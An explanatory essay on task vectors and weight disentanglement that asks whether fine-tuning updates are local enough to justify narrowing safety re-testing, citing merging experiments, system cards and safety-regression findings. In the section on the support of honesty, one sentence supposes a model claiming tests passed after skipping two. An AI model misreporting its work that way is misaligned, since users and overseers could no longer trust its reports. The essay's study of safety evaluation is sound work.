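# Weight disentanglement and task-vector orthogonality as evidence that model updates have local effects

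## What is a task vector, and why would anyone want updates to be local?

A task vector is a neural network's weights after training on a task minus its weights before that training. Researchers add task vectors to a model to give it skills and subtract them to remove skills. Skills from separate training runs often survive when their task vectors are all added to a single model. One interpretation is that each vector affects only its own task and leaves the rest of the model as it was. This matters for safety because, if it were correct, a developer who made a small update to a model would need to run only a small set of tests.

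### Fine-tuning a model

A language model takes in text and generates more text using billions of numbers called weights, most of which are in large matrices. The developer first trains the model on a vast body of text (pre-training), then trains it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. Fine-tuning is any such further training on a smaller set of examples. It may change every weight, though usually only slightly.

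Suppose a software company wants a chat model to write code in its house style. The company collects requests from its engineers, pairs each with the code they would have liked to get back, and uploads the pairs to the model's provider, which runs the training. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to one such service, sets the minimum at 10 examples and mentions improvements from 50 to 100. OpenAI is now winding that service down and has closed it to new users. The trained model is still a chat model, so an engineer can also ask it about the dose of a medicine, or how to break into a competitor's network. The company and the provider hope it will answer those questions as the original did.

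Updating every weight takes a lot of compute and memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ fixed and trains a correction to it. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) writes the resulting matrix as W = W₀ + AB, where A is tall and thin and B is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, A and B together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W₀. The effect isn't necessarily that small, because the product AB can still change every entry of the matrix.

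### Task vectors and what people do with them

The task vector is τ = θ − θ₀, where θ₀ is the full list of a model's weights before fine-tuning and θ is the list afterwards. For a model with seven billion weights, τ has seven billion numbers. For a LoRA fine-tune, it consists of the products AB, one for each matrix the customer trained.

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced task vectors in 2022, along with three operations on them that together go by the name of task arithmetic.

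The first is addition, which aims to combine the skills of several fine-tuned models in one set of weights: θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …), where λ is a scaling factor tuned by the experimenter. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, separately on eight image-classification tasks and added up the eight vectors. Their best combined model kept about 91% of the accuracy of the eight specialists. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) repeated plain addition on six pre-trained models, some of them versions of CLIP and some of the text model T5, and the combined models kept between 77% and 91% of single-task accuracy.

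Subtraction, or negation, uses θ₀ − λτ to remove a behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments to make a "toxicity" vector, then subtracted it from the original model. The share of generated texts that a classifier labelled toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, changed by no more than half a point. The edit looks very local, but perplexity on Wikipedia is only one coarse control. The experiment also could not have shown damage to refusals, because GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse anything.

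The third operation, analogy, has smaller effects. Suppose we have many photos of lions and of dogs, and many sketches of dogs, but no sketches of lions. We can build a vector for lion sketches as τ(dog sketches) + τ(lion photos) − τ(dog photos). Across four such missing cases, this raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the pre-trained model, about as much as a hundred labelled examples of the missing kind would have.

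Addition is one form of model merging, which means combining the weights of several fine-tuned models into one model without further training. Song and Zheng (2026) survey the practice in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* and most emphasize the precondition that all the models start from the same pre-trained weights. Renumbering a network's hidden units doesn't change what it computes, so two networks trained from different starting points may store the same feature in different places, and adding their weights mixes up unrelated things. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights keep the same numbering and also stay close to those weights. Song and Zheng note that addition also assumes the task vectors lie in "approximately orthogonal subspaces", meaning roughly at right angles to one another.

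Weight disentanglement is the property that each task vector changes the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs. Merging a coding update and a translation update without harm suggests that they have this property, but doesn't establish it. Merging experiments look for interference, which is a change that one update makes to behaviour another update was meant to set. The customer's engineers have more to fear from spillover, which is a change to any output outside the update's own task, whether or not there is a second update. A coding fine-tune could merge with a translation fine-tune without interference and still alter the answer about the medicine, which belongs to neither task. Here, a "local" update is one with negligible spillover.

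### The cost of testing everything again

Suppose the provider tested its chat model thoroughly before release for refusals, honesty, help with weapons, and how it treats people in distress. The customer's fine-tune then changes the weights. Strictly speaking, the test results now describe a model that the customer is not using, so somebody has to work out which tests need repeating.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives a sensible general rule for what one may infer from an evaluation after a system changes. Task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the system can carry over, but claims about the model's outputs need new evidence when the tested build "changes materially". An argument for locality could show that the build has not changed materially outside coding. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026)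 is stricter and recommends safety checks across versions after weight updates, on the configuration to be deployed. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) presents models that score well on safety before a harmless update and badly after it.

The stricter advice takes more testing than it may seem to. If a model fails on a share p of some kind of request, the chance that n independent prompts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, that chance is about 5%. So a tester who sees no failures in 300 prompts can say, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a million such requests a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day. The prompts also have to be independent draws from the requests that matter, since 300 rewordings of the same question provide far less evidence than 300 independent prompts.

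Providers work with rates well below 1%. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking (the safety document published with the model), OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would not violate its harassment policy, which means about one violation in 2,100 outputs. To establish by the same reasoning that a fine-tuned version does no worse on this one policy, a tester would need some 6,400 prompts without a failure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate at the usual 5% significance level, the tester would need around 50,000 prompts for each of the two versions.

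Fine-tuning also varies from run to run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), from the National Research Council Canada, argues that a robust safety estimate requires several rounds of fine-tuning, generation and evaluation, across a range of the settings available to users, and acknowledges that this takes substantial computation. Developers also keep updating their models. OpenAI's index of system cards, *Deployment safety*, has two separate entries for October 2026 updates to a single model, GPT-6 Luna. A sound reason to skip most of the tests would save a lot of money.

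### The argument for testing only the update's own domain

Such a reason would run roughly as follows.

1. The update is nearly orthogonal to the weight directions that carry the model's other behaviour.
2. Nearly orthogonal updates do not interfere.
3. An update that leaves other tested tasks alone leaves safety dispositions alone too.

Therefore, only the update's own domain needs re-testing.

Two weight changes are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their cosine similarity, τ₁·τ₂ / (‖τ₁‖‖τ₂‖), is zero. Premise 1 is appealing because modern models have billions of weights, and in a space with that many dimensions almost any two unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain this most clearly in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. If d directions matter for safety in a model with n weights, and an update points in a random direction, then about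 d/n of the update's squared length falls along the directions that matter. With 1,000 sensitive directions and seven billion weights, that is one part in seven million. Springer and colleagues reject this intuition as "false reassurance", because fine-tuning on harmless data does weaken refusals in practice. Their calculation assumes that the update's direction is random, which is not true of training.

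Premise 2 is the step from weights to behaviour. One can compute the angle between two weight updates without running the model. But the customer cares about what the model writes, and a network's outputs do not depend on its weights in a simple additive way. So even if the coding update is at right angles to everything else, we still need a reason to think that no other behaviour will change.

The need for premise 3 is less obvious. If someone could list all the weight directions that carry refusals and honesty, the first two premises would be enough. In practice, researchers measure what they have, which is mostly other skills. They find that the coding update is orthogonal to a translation update, or that translation scores hold steady, and hope that safety behaves the same way. But a safety disposition, such as refusing dangerous requests or not deceiving the user, is meant to hold across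 all inputs, including those about code, while a skill like translation has its own inputs that a tester can sample. A request for malware is a coding request, so an update could be perfectly local, changing only the model's answers to coding requests, and still remove the refusal. The argument's conclusion would survive this only if the people who re-test "coding" test for more than whether the code runs.

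### Has anyone relied on it?

No published safety assessment appears to use this argument. Developers sometimes apply old results to a new version or run fewer tests on it, but for different reasons.

The nearest real counterpart to the customer's fine-tune is GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained further on coding tasks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) reports how well the model refuses requests in eleven categories of disallowed content, none of them specific to code, and how well it resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). Compared with GPT-5's reasoning version, the coding model scored higher in seven categories and lower in four. The two largest drops, equal in size, were in instructions for self-harm (from 0.955 to 0.919) and threatening harassment (from 0.755 to 0.719). OpenAI attributed the drops to natural noise in the evaluation.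 That may well be right, but it depends on the sample sizes, which the addendum doesn't give. With 300 prompts per model, the self-harm gap could easily be chance, but with 1,000 that would be unlikely. OpenAI did carry over GPT-5's "High" rating for biological and chemical risk. This kept the corresponding safeguards on, so an error there would more likely have meant too much caution than too little.

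OpenAI again published refusal scores from ordinary conversation for the later GPT-5.3-Codex, though it said it did not believe they reflected real-world risk for a model built for coding.

Two other cases come closer to the argument's conclusion, because in both the developer judged that a small change to a familiar model probably has small effects. In its o1 system card, under *Scope of testing*, OpenAI judged that earlier frontier test results still applied to a later release because the changes were "incremental post-training improvements" and the base model was the same. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes an "abridged" set of safeguards evaluations for Claude Opus 4.1, "given the scope of these updates". Neither developer cited measurements of angles between weight changes as support, and Anthropic still tested for differences from the previous version.

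Some safety frameworks make re-testing depend on capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one provider's promise to re-evaluate before major updates that "could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". A fine-tune on house-style code would probably not trigger re-testing under such a rule, and neither would an update that weakened refusals without adding any ability. The large providers do also run safety tests on customers' fine-tuned models. OpenAI tests each one in 13 safety categories, from hate to instructions for self-harm, whatever the customer trained it to do, and blocks the model if too many answers in a category fail. Microsoft evaluates a fine-tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

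Broad re-testing can find regressions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compared the updated GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced and found no significant difference in most safety scores, but a significant regression in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI saw no matching increase in trials with real users and said it would investigate the discrepancy. Because this was a general model replacement rather than a narrow fine-tune, it is weak evidence about whether narrow updates spill over. It does show that one safety score can drop while most others hold steady, and a reduced set of tests could miss that drop.

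Research on building safer models does use locality as a working assumption. *EnchTable* (2025), which transfers safety training from one model to another, starts from the property that operations on task vectors "only affect their associated domains". *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reasons from geometry in the opposite direction to the customer's case. It reports that safety training with LoRA produces a change nearly orthogonal to the directions the model already relies on, with a similarity typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 when all the weights are trained. The paper gives this as the reason the safety "patch" leaves general ability intact. An engineer who wrongly assumes locality when designing a patch can still discover the mistake by testing the patched model, but a tester who used the same assumption to decide what to test would have no later check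 to catch it.

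## What does weight disentanglement claim, and what has been shown?

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) introduced the term "weight disentanglement" to explain why adding task vectors works. The paper's definition covers everything a model does, but its experiments mostly examine the tasks being merged.

### The definition

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on an input x. Each task t has a task vector τₜ and a support Dₜ, which is the set of inputs that belong to the task. The supports must not overlap. Each vector also gets a coefficient αₜ, which sets how much of it goes into the merged model. The network is weight disentangled, over some range of coefficients, if two conditions hold:

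- **In-domain:** if x is in Dₜ, then f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ).
- **Out-of-domain:** if x is in none of the supports, then f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = f(x; θ₀).

If we add a coding vector and a translation vector to a chat model, the in-domain clause requires the model to answer coding requests exactly as the coding fine-tune would, and translation requests exactly as the translation fine-tune would. The out-of-domain clause requires it to answer a question about a medicine's dose exactly as the original chat model did.

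Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also give an equivalent form, in which the output is a sum of pieces, one for each task and one for all other inputs. Each piece is zero outside its own region of inputs. The pieces don't have to be linear in the weights, and a model could be perfectly disentangled and bad at every task.

The software company from the previous section has only one update. With a single task, the in-domain clause reduces to f(x; θ₀ + ατ) = f(x; θ₀ + ατ), which is true of any model. Everything the company wants to know therefore depends on the out-of-domain clause. The chat model's refusals and honesty are already part of the starting weights θ₀, so the out-of-domain clause would have to guarantee that the update preserves them.

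Later work tends to keep both clauses of the definition but concentrate on the in-domain one. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, call the in-domain condition "the core challenge". They derive it by assuming that different tasks use different internal features, which they acknowledge rarely holds in practice. For inputs that belong to no task, they argue by analogy that processing "should ideally not rely on the specialized features of any task". That seems doubtful in a language model. A question about a medicine and a request for code both require the model to follow an instruction and work out what the user wants, and fine-tuning on code could change how it does either. *DivMerge* (2025) applies the definition to language models, but the benefit it describes is preserved performance on all the merged tasks, which is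 again the in-domain clause.

### Additivity, interference and spillover

The example below uses invented numbers to show that three things that are easily confused can occur separately. Suppose we can measure a model's tendency to add a warning to its answer, on a scale where the original model scores 0.

| Input | Coding vector alone | Translation vector alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding request A | +2 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
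| Coding request B | +2 | 0 | +3 |
| Medicine question | −1 | +1 | 0 |

On request A the effects are additive, meaning that the joint effect is the sum of the separate ones. The translation vector still interferes, because it changes a score that the coding vector was meant to set. On request B the translation vector has no effect by itself but adds a point when the coding vector is present. The effects are therefore not additive, and testing the translation vector alone would not reveal the problem.

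Both vectors change the output on the medicine question, which neither was meant to affect, and the two changes happen to cancel. The merged model would therefore pass both a test of additivity and a comparison with the original model. But the company deploys the coding vector alone, so its users would get the change of −1.

Weight disentanglement rules out the cases in all three rows, so it is a much stronger property than additivity, and evidence for additivity can't establish it. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026), a study of language models, restricts its conclusions to "additive composition" and finds that even additive composition depends on the input.

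### The disentanglement error

To measure how far a model is from being disentangled, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues take two tasks and compute the disentanglement error:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = P₁[ f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) ≠ f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) ] + P₂[ f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂) ≠ f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) ]

Here P₁ and P₂ are probabilities over inputs drawn from task 1 and task 2. ξ adds up how often the merged model disagrees with each single-task model on inputs from that model's task. The general definition allows any measure of distance between outputs, but for image classifiers the distance is whether the predicted labels differ.

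Suppose we test 1,000 images from each task. The merged model's predictions differ from the first single-task model's on 80 images of task 1, and from the second's on 50 images of task 2. Then ξ = 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13, out of a maximum of 2. Suppose merging also changed the predictions on a third of all images from neither task. The out-of-domain clause would fail badly, but ξ would still be 0.13, because it is calculated only from images of the two tasks.

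ξ does contain some information about spillover. If we set α₂ = 0, the first term vanishes, since it now compares a model with itself. The second term becomes the rate at which τ₁, acting alone, changes the original model's answers on task 2's inputs. That is a spillover rate, though only onto one set of inputs that the experimenter picked.

A single fine-tuned model, deployed as it is, is at such a point, with coefficients (1, 0). *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) reports errors close to zero along the diagonal, where the two coefficients are equal, and treats this as the most relevant case because merging normally uses equal coefficients. A low error on the diagonal does not imply a low error at (1, 0). A classifier fine-tuned on a task is usually confident on that task's inputs, so a second vector has to change its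 outputs a lot to change its answer. The original model is often less confident on the same inputs, so a smaller change may be enough.

Counting changed labels also misses changes in probability that leave the top answer the same. For example, ξ doesn't change if the top answer's probability falls from 95% to 55%. This hardly matters for a traffic sign, but it would matter a great deal if the top answer were a refusal, because users can ask again and may get a different answer.

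### Adding and subtracting tasks in CLIP

The main experiments use three sizes of CLIP and the eight image-classification tasks from the original work on task arithmetic: car models, textures, scenes, traffic signs, two sets of satellite or aerial images, and two sets of digits. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of CLIP on each task, added up the eight task vectors, and multiplied the sum by a single coefficient. They tried coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one that worked best on held-out data.

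They did the same with linearised models, which replace the network with its first-order approximation around the starting weights, f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀). The gradient ∇f gives the rate at which the output changes with each weight. The results for the smallest model, ViT-B/32, were as follows.

| Model | Average accuracy on the eight tasks | Share of single-task accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 48.4% | – |
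| Ordinary task vectors, added | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| The same vectors in the linearised model | 57.1% | 81.9% |
| Vectors trained in linearised form | 76.5% | 85.4% |

Simply adding the task vectors improves the original model by 23 points without further training, but loses almost a quarter of the specialist models' performance. The vectors clearly interfere with each other, though the merged model is still useful. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison and got 70.3% for ordinary vectors and 74.7% for linearised ones, so the result appears reliable.

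Ordinary addition worked better in larger models. The largest, ViT-L/14, kept 88.8% of single-task accuracy and had a low ξ over a wider range of coefficients. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that this is because each weight in a larger model has to move less to fit the same examples. If the trend continued, it would favour locality in today's much larger models, but three image models are weak evidence that it does.

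The number of vectors combined also matters, and ξ is measured for only two at a time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow harmful training makes a model broadly harmful, notes that in the original work on task arithmetic, pairs of vectors kept 98.9% of specialised performance, well above the share kept when all eight were combined. It adds that these figures come from image classifiers with every weight trained, not from language models trained with LoRA. For text, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested one pair of tasks, film-review sentiment and question answering, on the small model T5-Base, and also found a region of low error around the starting weights.

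In the image models, ξ is small when both coefficients are small and grows once they exceed 1. This is consistent with practice, where the best merging coefficient is usually below 1. It is weaker support for skipping tests, because a merge with a coefficient of 0.3 contains only 30% of each update, while the company deploys its whole coding update.

Subtraction gives only weak evidence for the out-of-domain clause, because the experimenters chose the coefficient to preserve accuracy on the control task. Subtracting a task's vector from ViT-B/32 cut average accuracy on that task from 48.4% to 24.0%, while accuracy on the control, a large set of everyday images called ImageNet, fell from 63.4% to 60.7%. The experimenters had picked the coefficient that gave the lowest accuracy on the target task while keeping at least 95% of the control accuracy. Across three model sizes and three ways of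 editing, all nine results kept between 94.6% and 96.0% of the control accuracy.

The control score stays steady because the rule for choosing the coefficient requires it to. The experiment measured how much of a task one can remove for a fixed loss of control accuracy, and linearised fine-tuning did better on that measure, lowering target accuracy to 10.9%. If the out-of-domain clause held on ImageNet, control accuracy would stay at 100% of its original value for every coefficient, and the rule would be unnecessary. The results instead cluster around the permitted limit, which suggests that a larger coefficient would have reduced control accuracy further.

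### Pre-training makes the difference

Disentanglement is not a general property of neural networks. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with networks that started from random weights. ViT-B/32 networks fine-tuned on single tasks reached an average accuracy of 48.5%. Adding the eight task vectors produced a network with an average accuracy of 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%.

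The kind of pre-training seems to matter too. A ViT-B/16 pre-trained to classify labeled ImageNet images kept only 52.2% of its single-task accuracy after task vectors were added, while a CLIP model of the same size, pre-trained to match images with text, kept 80.0%. Pre-training may not explain the whole gap, because the ImageNet model also needed a new output layer for each task.

It remains unclear how pre-training produces weight disentanglement. Favero (2025) restates these results in a doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, and lists as unanswered the question of which aspects of the training objective and the data are responsible. Without an answer, we can't use the way a model was trained to predict how disentangled it will be. We also don't know whether the further training that turns a language model into a chat model preserves the property.

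### Why linear fine-tuning is not the explanation

Before 2023, the leading explanation was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network behaves as if it were linear. In a linear model, the effects of two vectors add up by construction, so applying both changes the output by τ₁·∇f plus τ₂·∇f.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether ordinary fine-tuning is linear by putting its task vectors into a linearised model. If it were, the linearised model would perform about as well as the original. Its accuracy on single tasks was clearly lower at every model size, and when task vectors were added together it scored 57.1%, compared with 71.4% for the original. The non-linear part of the network therefore contributes both to accuracy on single tasks and to accuracy after the task vectors are added.

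The old explanation also has a logical gap, because linearity makes effects additive but does not guarantee that tasks won't interfere. In the invented table, the effects on coding request A are perfectly additive even though one vector interferes with another. Two tasks avoid interference in a linear model only if τ₂·∇f(x; θ₀) is zero on every input x of task 1, which means the update τ₂ must be orthogonal to the gradient at each of those inputs.

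Linearised models are more disentangled in practice. In the CLIP results, they keep a larger share of single-task accuracy, and their absolute accuracy is lower only when the task vectors come from ordinary training. Training in linearised form removes most of that disadvantage, but it roughly doubles the memory needed for training, and the finished model takes two or three times as long to run. Ordinary fine-tuning, including with LoRA, trains the non-linear model, so the better results don't apply to the model a typical customer gets.

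Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tested how close LoRA comes to being linear in a language model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights, with and without a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. They then compared its predictions with those of a linearised counterpart, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. A fairly strong penalty reduced the divergence from 0.54 to 0.43 on a film-review task and from 0.21 to 0.14 on a grammar task, while accuracy hardly changed. So ordinary LoRA fine-tuning is not fully linear, and how far it departs from linearity depends on the task and the settings. The penalty reduces the departure but doesn't remove it. The comparison covers only inputs from the training task, so it doesn't show whether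 the update was local.

### Localised eigenfunctions

For linearised models, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues offer an explanation of where disentanglement comes from. Fine-tuning such a model changes its output at an input x by

β₁k(x₁, x) + β₂k(x₂, x) + …

with one term for each training example. The function k is the neural tangent kernel, k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀). It is large when the same weights matter, in the same way, for both inputs. If a photo of a car has a kernel value of zero with every aerial image in a training set, then training on the aerial images leaves the answer about the car alone.

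A kernel has eigenfunctions, which are fixed patterns over the space of inputs, and every function the linearised model can learn is a weighted sum of them. A localised eigenfunction is zero outside one region of that space, such as the region containing aerial images. If a model can represent each task using only eigenfunctions localised to that task's inputs, then tasks with other kinds of input contribute exactly zero on an aerial image, so the tasks can't interfere.

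In a contrasting example, the inputs are spread evenly around a ring. The eigenfunctions of standard untrained networks are then sines and cosines, which extend around the whole ring. To learn something on one arc, the network has to combine waves that are also non-zero on every other arc. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove that these networks can't do task arithmetic in this setting, which agrees with its failure when training starts from random weights.

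They then looked for localisation in the real model. Using 200 training images from each of two datasets, they computed the eigenfunctions that a linearised ViT-B/32 uses to classify aerial images. They measured the strength of these functions on aerial images and on photos of cars. The functions were much stronger on the aerial images. An untrained network showed the same pattern, but far more weakly.

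The eigenfunction account is a good one, but it doesn't establish that an update is local. It applies to the linearised model, and CLIP doesn't behave like that model in ordinary fine-tuning. The proof and the measurements also cover only the supports of the tasks involved, so an eigenfunction that is strong on aerial images and zero on cars could take any value on a chest X-ray. Localised eigenfunctions aren't strictly necessary for disentanglement either, since contributions from several eigenfunctions can cancel on another task's inputs.

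### Do outputs outside the task stay the same?

Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024) ran a much more direct test in *LiNeS*. The group included all three researchers behind the 2023 definition and used the same ViT-B/32 model and eight tasks. Fine-tuning on one task at a time raised accuracy on that task from 48.3% to 90.5% and lowered accuracy on the other seven from 48.3% to 38.0%.

If the updates had been local, accuracy on the other tasks would have stayed at 48.3%. It fell by 10.3 points, so at least 10.3% of the answers changed. The true share is probably higher, because swapping one wrong answer for another doesn't affect accuracy. LoRA fine-tunes showed the same kind of loss, and more of it at higher ranks. Most of the damage was unnecessary, since shrinking the update in the network's early layers brought accuracy on the other tasks back to 48.0% and barely weakened the new skill.

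So the model that provides the best-known evidence for disentanglement fails the out-of-domain clause by a wide margin when one whole update is applied at full strength. This is compatible with the merging results, because those experiments use smaller coefficients and test whether a strong new skill survives the addition of other vectors. Wang and colleagues tested whether weaker existing abilities survive one full-strength vector, which is much closer to the software company's situation.

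Merging language models can affect their performance on tasks that the merge did not target, and the size of the effect depends on how they are merged. *MergeBench* (2025) finds that merged models forget some of what the base model could do on unrelated tasks, but that smaller coefficients reduce the loss and that merging preserves more of the base model's knowledge than training one model on all the tasks together. *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) compares two ways of merging the same specialist versions of Qwen3-1.7B, using tests that none of the specialists had trained for. Average accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems was 64.8% with one method and 74.5% with the other, and only the higher score was comparable to the original model's.

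In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), by contrast, merged versions of Google's PaLM-2 usually beat their base model on held-out tasks. Such improvements violate the out-of-domain clause just as losses do, because they mean that the updates affect the model's behaviour outside their own supports. There is no reason to expect that all such effects will be desirable.

### What is the support of honesty?

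Image datasets with separate supports are easy to choose, such as traffic sign photos and aerial images. Language tasks are harder to separate. For example, a request to translate the comments in a program belongs to both coding and translation. Honesty is even harder to separate, because its natural support is the set of all inputs, which overlaps with the support of every other task.

Suppose we drop the rule against overlapping supports and treat honesty as a task with its own vector and with all inputs as its support. The in-domain clause would then require that, on every input, only the honesty vector affects the output. Any other update, such as a coding vector, would be disentangled from honesty only if it never changed the output, even on coding requests.

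If one narrows the support to situations where a model might deceive somebody, honesty has the same problem as refusing to write malware, because many of those situations are coding requests. For example, a user might ask whether the tests passed after the model skipped two of them.

A more promising approach could be to let the wording and the code vary, and require only that some feature of the output, such as whether the model reports its results truthfully, keeps its old distribution. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, develop a similar idea for models that generate text one token at a time. In their simplest example, one model has learned to copy a string while replacing each A with B, and another to copy it while replacing each C with D. A single string can contain both As and Cs, so each skill has its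 own positions in the generated text instead of its own set of prompts. If each model behaves like a plain copying model at all other positions, and the positions are independent of one another, then a combined model provably performs both replacements.

The result does not transfer directly to fine-tunes, because Kumar and colleagues combine the models' output probabilities rather than their weights. It also assumes that each specialist does not affect the other positions, which is what we would want to find out about a coding update. In the more realistic version of the theory, a skill's positions can depend on the text so far, but at most one skill may apply at any step. This condition suits a proof in which each line uses one identity, but not honesty, which has to operate at the same time as the coding skill when the model writes that all the tests have passed.

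## When does orthogonality between updates prevent interference?

The case for testing an update only on its own domain depends on nearly orthogonal updates not interfering with each other. They can interfere, even in a model with two weights. Extra conditions can rule this out, but they mostly concern the angle between an update and the gradients of the outputs we want to keep, which can be very different from the angle between two updates.

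### The first-order effect of an update

Take one number that the model computes for an input x, such as the score it gives to the first word of a refusal, and call it f(x; θ). Write J(x) for its gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) at the starting weights, which gives the output's rate of change with each weight. When we add a small update τ₂, each weight contributes its change times its rate, so

f(x; θ₀ + τ₂) − f(x; θ₀) ≈ τ₂·J(x).

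If we also add τ₁, the output changes by a further τ₁·J(x). The total change does not include the product τ₁·τ₂, which determines whether the two updates are orthogonal. That product could hardly summarise the interference, since it is one fixed number and the effect of τ₂ varies from prompt to prompt.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and output θ·x, so that its gradient with respect to θ is x. Let τ₁ = (1, 0) and τ₂ = (0, 1) be the updates for tasks 1 and 2, and let x = (1, 0.5) be an input from task 1. The updates are orthogonal, but τ₂ changes the output on x by 0.5, half as much as task 1's own update does. *Model Merging: Foundations and Algorithms*, cited here as *Model Merging* (2026), defines a measure of task interference that is zero by construction when the tasks' main weight directions are orthogonal, so it is zero in this example even though τ₂ affects task 1's input.

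Like any linearised model, this one is exactly additive. Both vectors together move the output by 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. But on an input from neither task, such as (0, 1), the second vector moves the output by 1, which is spillover. To rule that out, τ₂·J(x) would have to be zero on every input outside task 2, not only on task 1's inputs.

### When the angle between updates is informative

The angle between two updates would tell us something if each task vector were a combination of its own task's gradients:

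τ₁ = c₁J(x₁) + c₂J(x₂) + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are task 1's training inputs. Taking the product with τ₂ gives

τ₁·τ₂ = c₁(τ₂·J(x₁)) + c₂(τ₂·J(x₂)) + …

Each bracket is the first-order effect of τ₂ on one of task 1's inputs, so the angle is now connected to behaviour. In the toy example the assumption fails because τ₁ = (1, 0) is not a multiple of (1, 0.5). If τ₁ had been (2, 1), which is a multiple of (1, 0.5), any update orthogonal to it, such as (−1, 2), would have left the output on x unchanged.

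Even under this assumption, orthogonality to τ₁ only makes a weighted sum of τ₂'s effects on task 1's inputs zero, so the individual effects can be nonzero and cancel. Suppose task 1 has two inputs, (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). Their average is (1, 0), so τ₁ = (1, 0) lies in the span of the task's gradients. The orthogonal update τ₂ = (0, 1) raises the output by 0.5 on the first input and lowers it by 0.5 on the second. To protect every input, τ₂ must be orthogonal to every gradient of task 1. Orthogonality to τ₁ alone is enough only in special cases, such as when the task's gradients all lie along one line.

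The span assumption holds exactly for a linearised model trained by plain gradient descent, since each step is a weighted sum of the training examples' gradients and those gradients never change. It is also reasonable when someone trains only a final linear layer on fixed features. Ordinary fine-tuning departs from it in several ways. The Adam optimiser rescales each weight's step separately, weight decay pulls the weights towards zero regardless of the examples, and LoRA restricts the update to low-rank matrices.

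The gradients also change early in training. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, fine-tuned CLIP on one image task while tracking how its outputs would respond to another task's vector. After about 16 of 2,000 training steps, the predicted response had typically rotated by 45 degrees but barely changed in size. Most of a task vector therefore comes from gradients quite unlike those at the starting weights.

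The assumption also concerns only task 1's inputs. A question about a medicine belongs to neither of the customer's tasks, so the orthogonality of the coding and translation vectors is no reason to expect the model's answer to stay the same.

### The second-order term

For larger updates we also need H(x), the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Its entry for a pair of weights gives the rate at which changing one weight alters the output's sensitivity to the other. To second order, the two updates together change the output by

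τ₁·J(x) + τ₂·J(x) + ½τ₁·H(x)τ₁ + ½τ₂·H(x)τ₂ + τ₁·H(x)τ₂.

Every term except the last involves a single update and would be there if we applied that update alone. The cross term τ₁·H(x)τ₂ is the second-order departure from additivity. Orthogonality doesn't remove it, because H(x) can turn τ₂ to point along τ₁. (*When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* isolates the same kind of interaction in language models by first subtracting each vector's own nonlinear effect.)

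Now let the output be θ₁θ₂, the product of the two weights, with both weights starting at zero. Adding the update (1, 0) gives 1 × 0 = 0, and adding (0, 1) gives 0 × 1 = 0, but adding both gives 1 × 1 = 1. The updates are orthogonal, the gradient at the starting point is zero, and testing each update separately would show no effect.

Neural networks multiply weights together in many places, so orthogonal updates can still interact. Suppose two consecutive layers multiply their input x by W₁ and then by W₂, and that one update adds A to W₁ while another adds B to W₂. The updates change different weights, so they are exactly orthogonal. With both applied, the output is (W₂ + B)(W₁ + A)x, which contains a term, BAx, that neither update produces alone.

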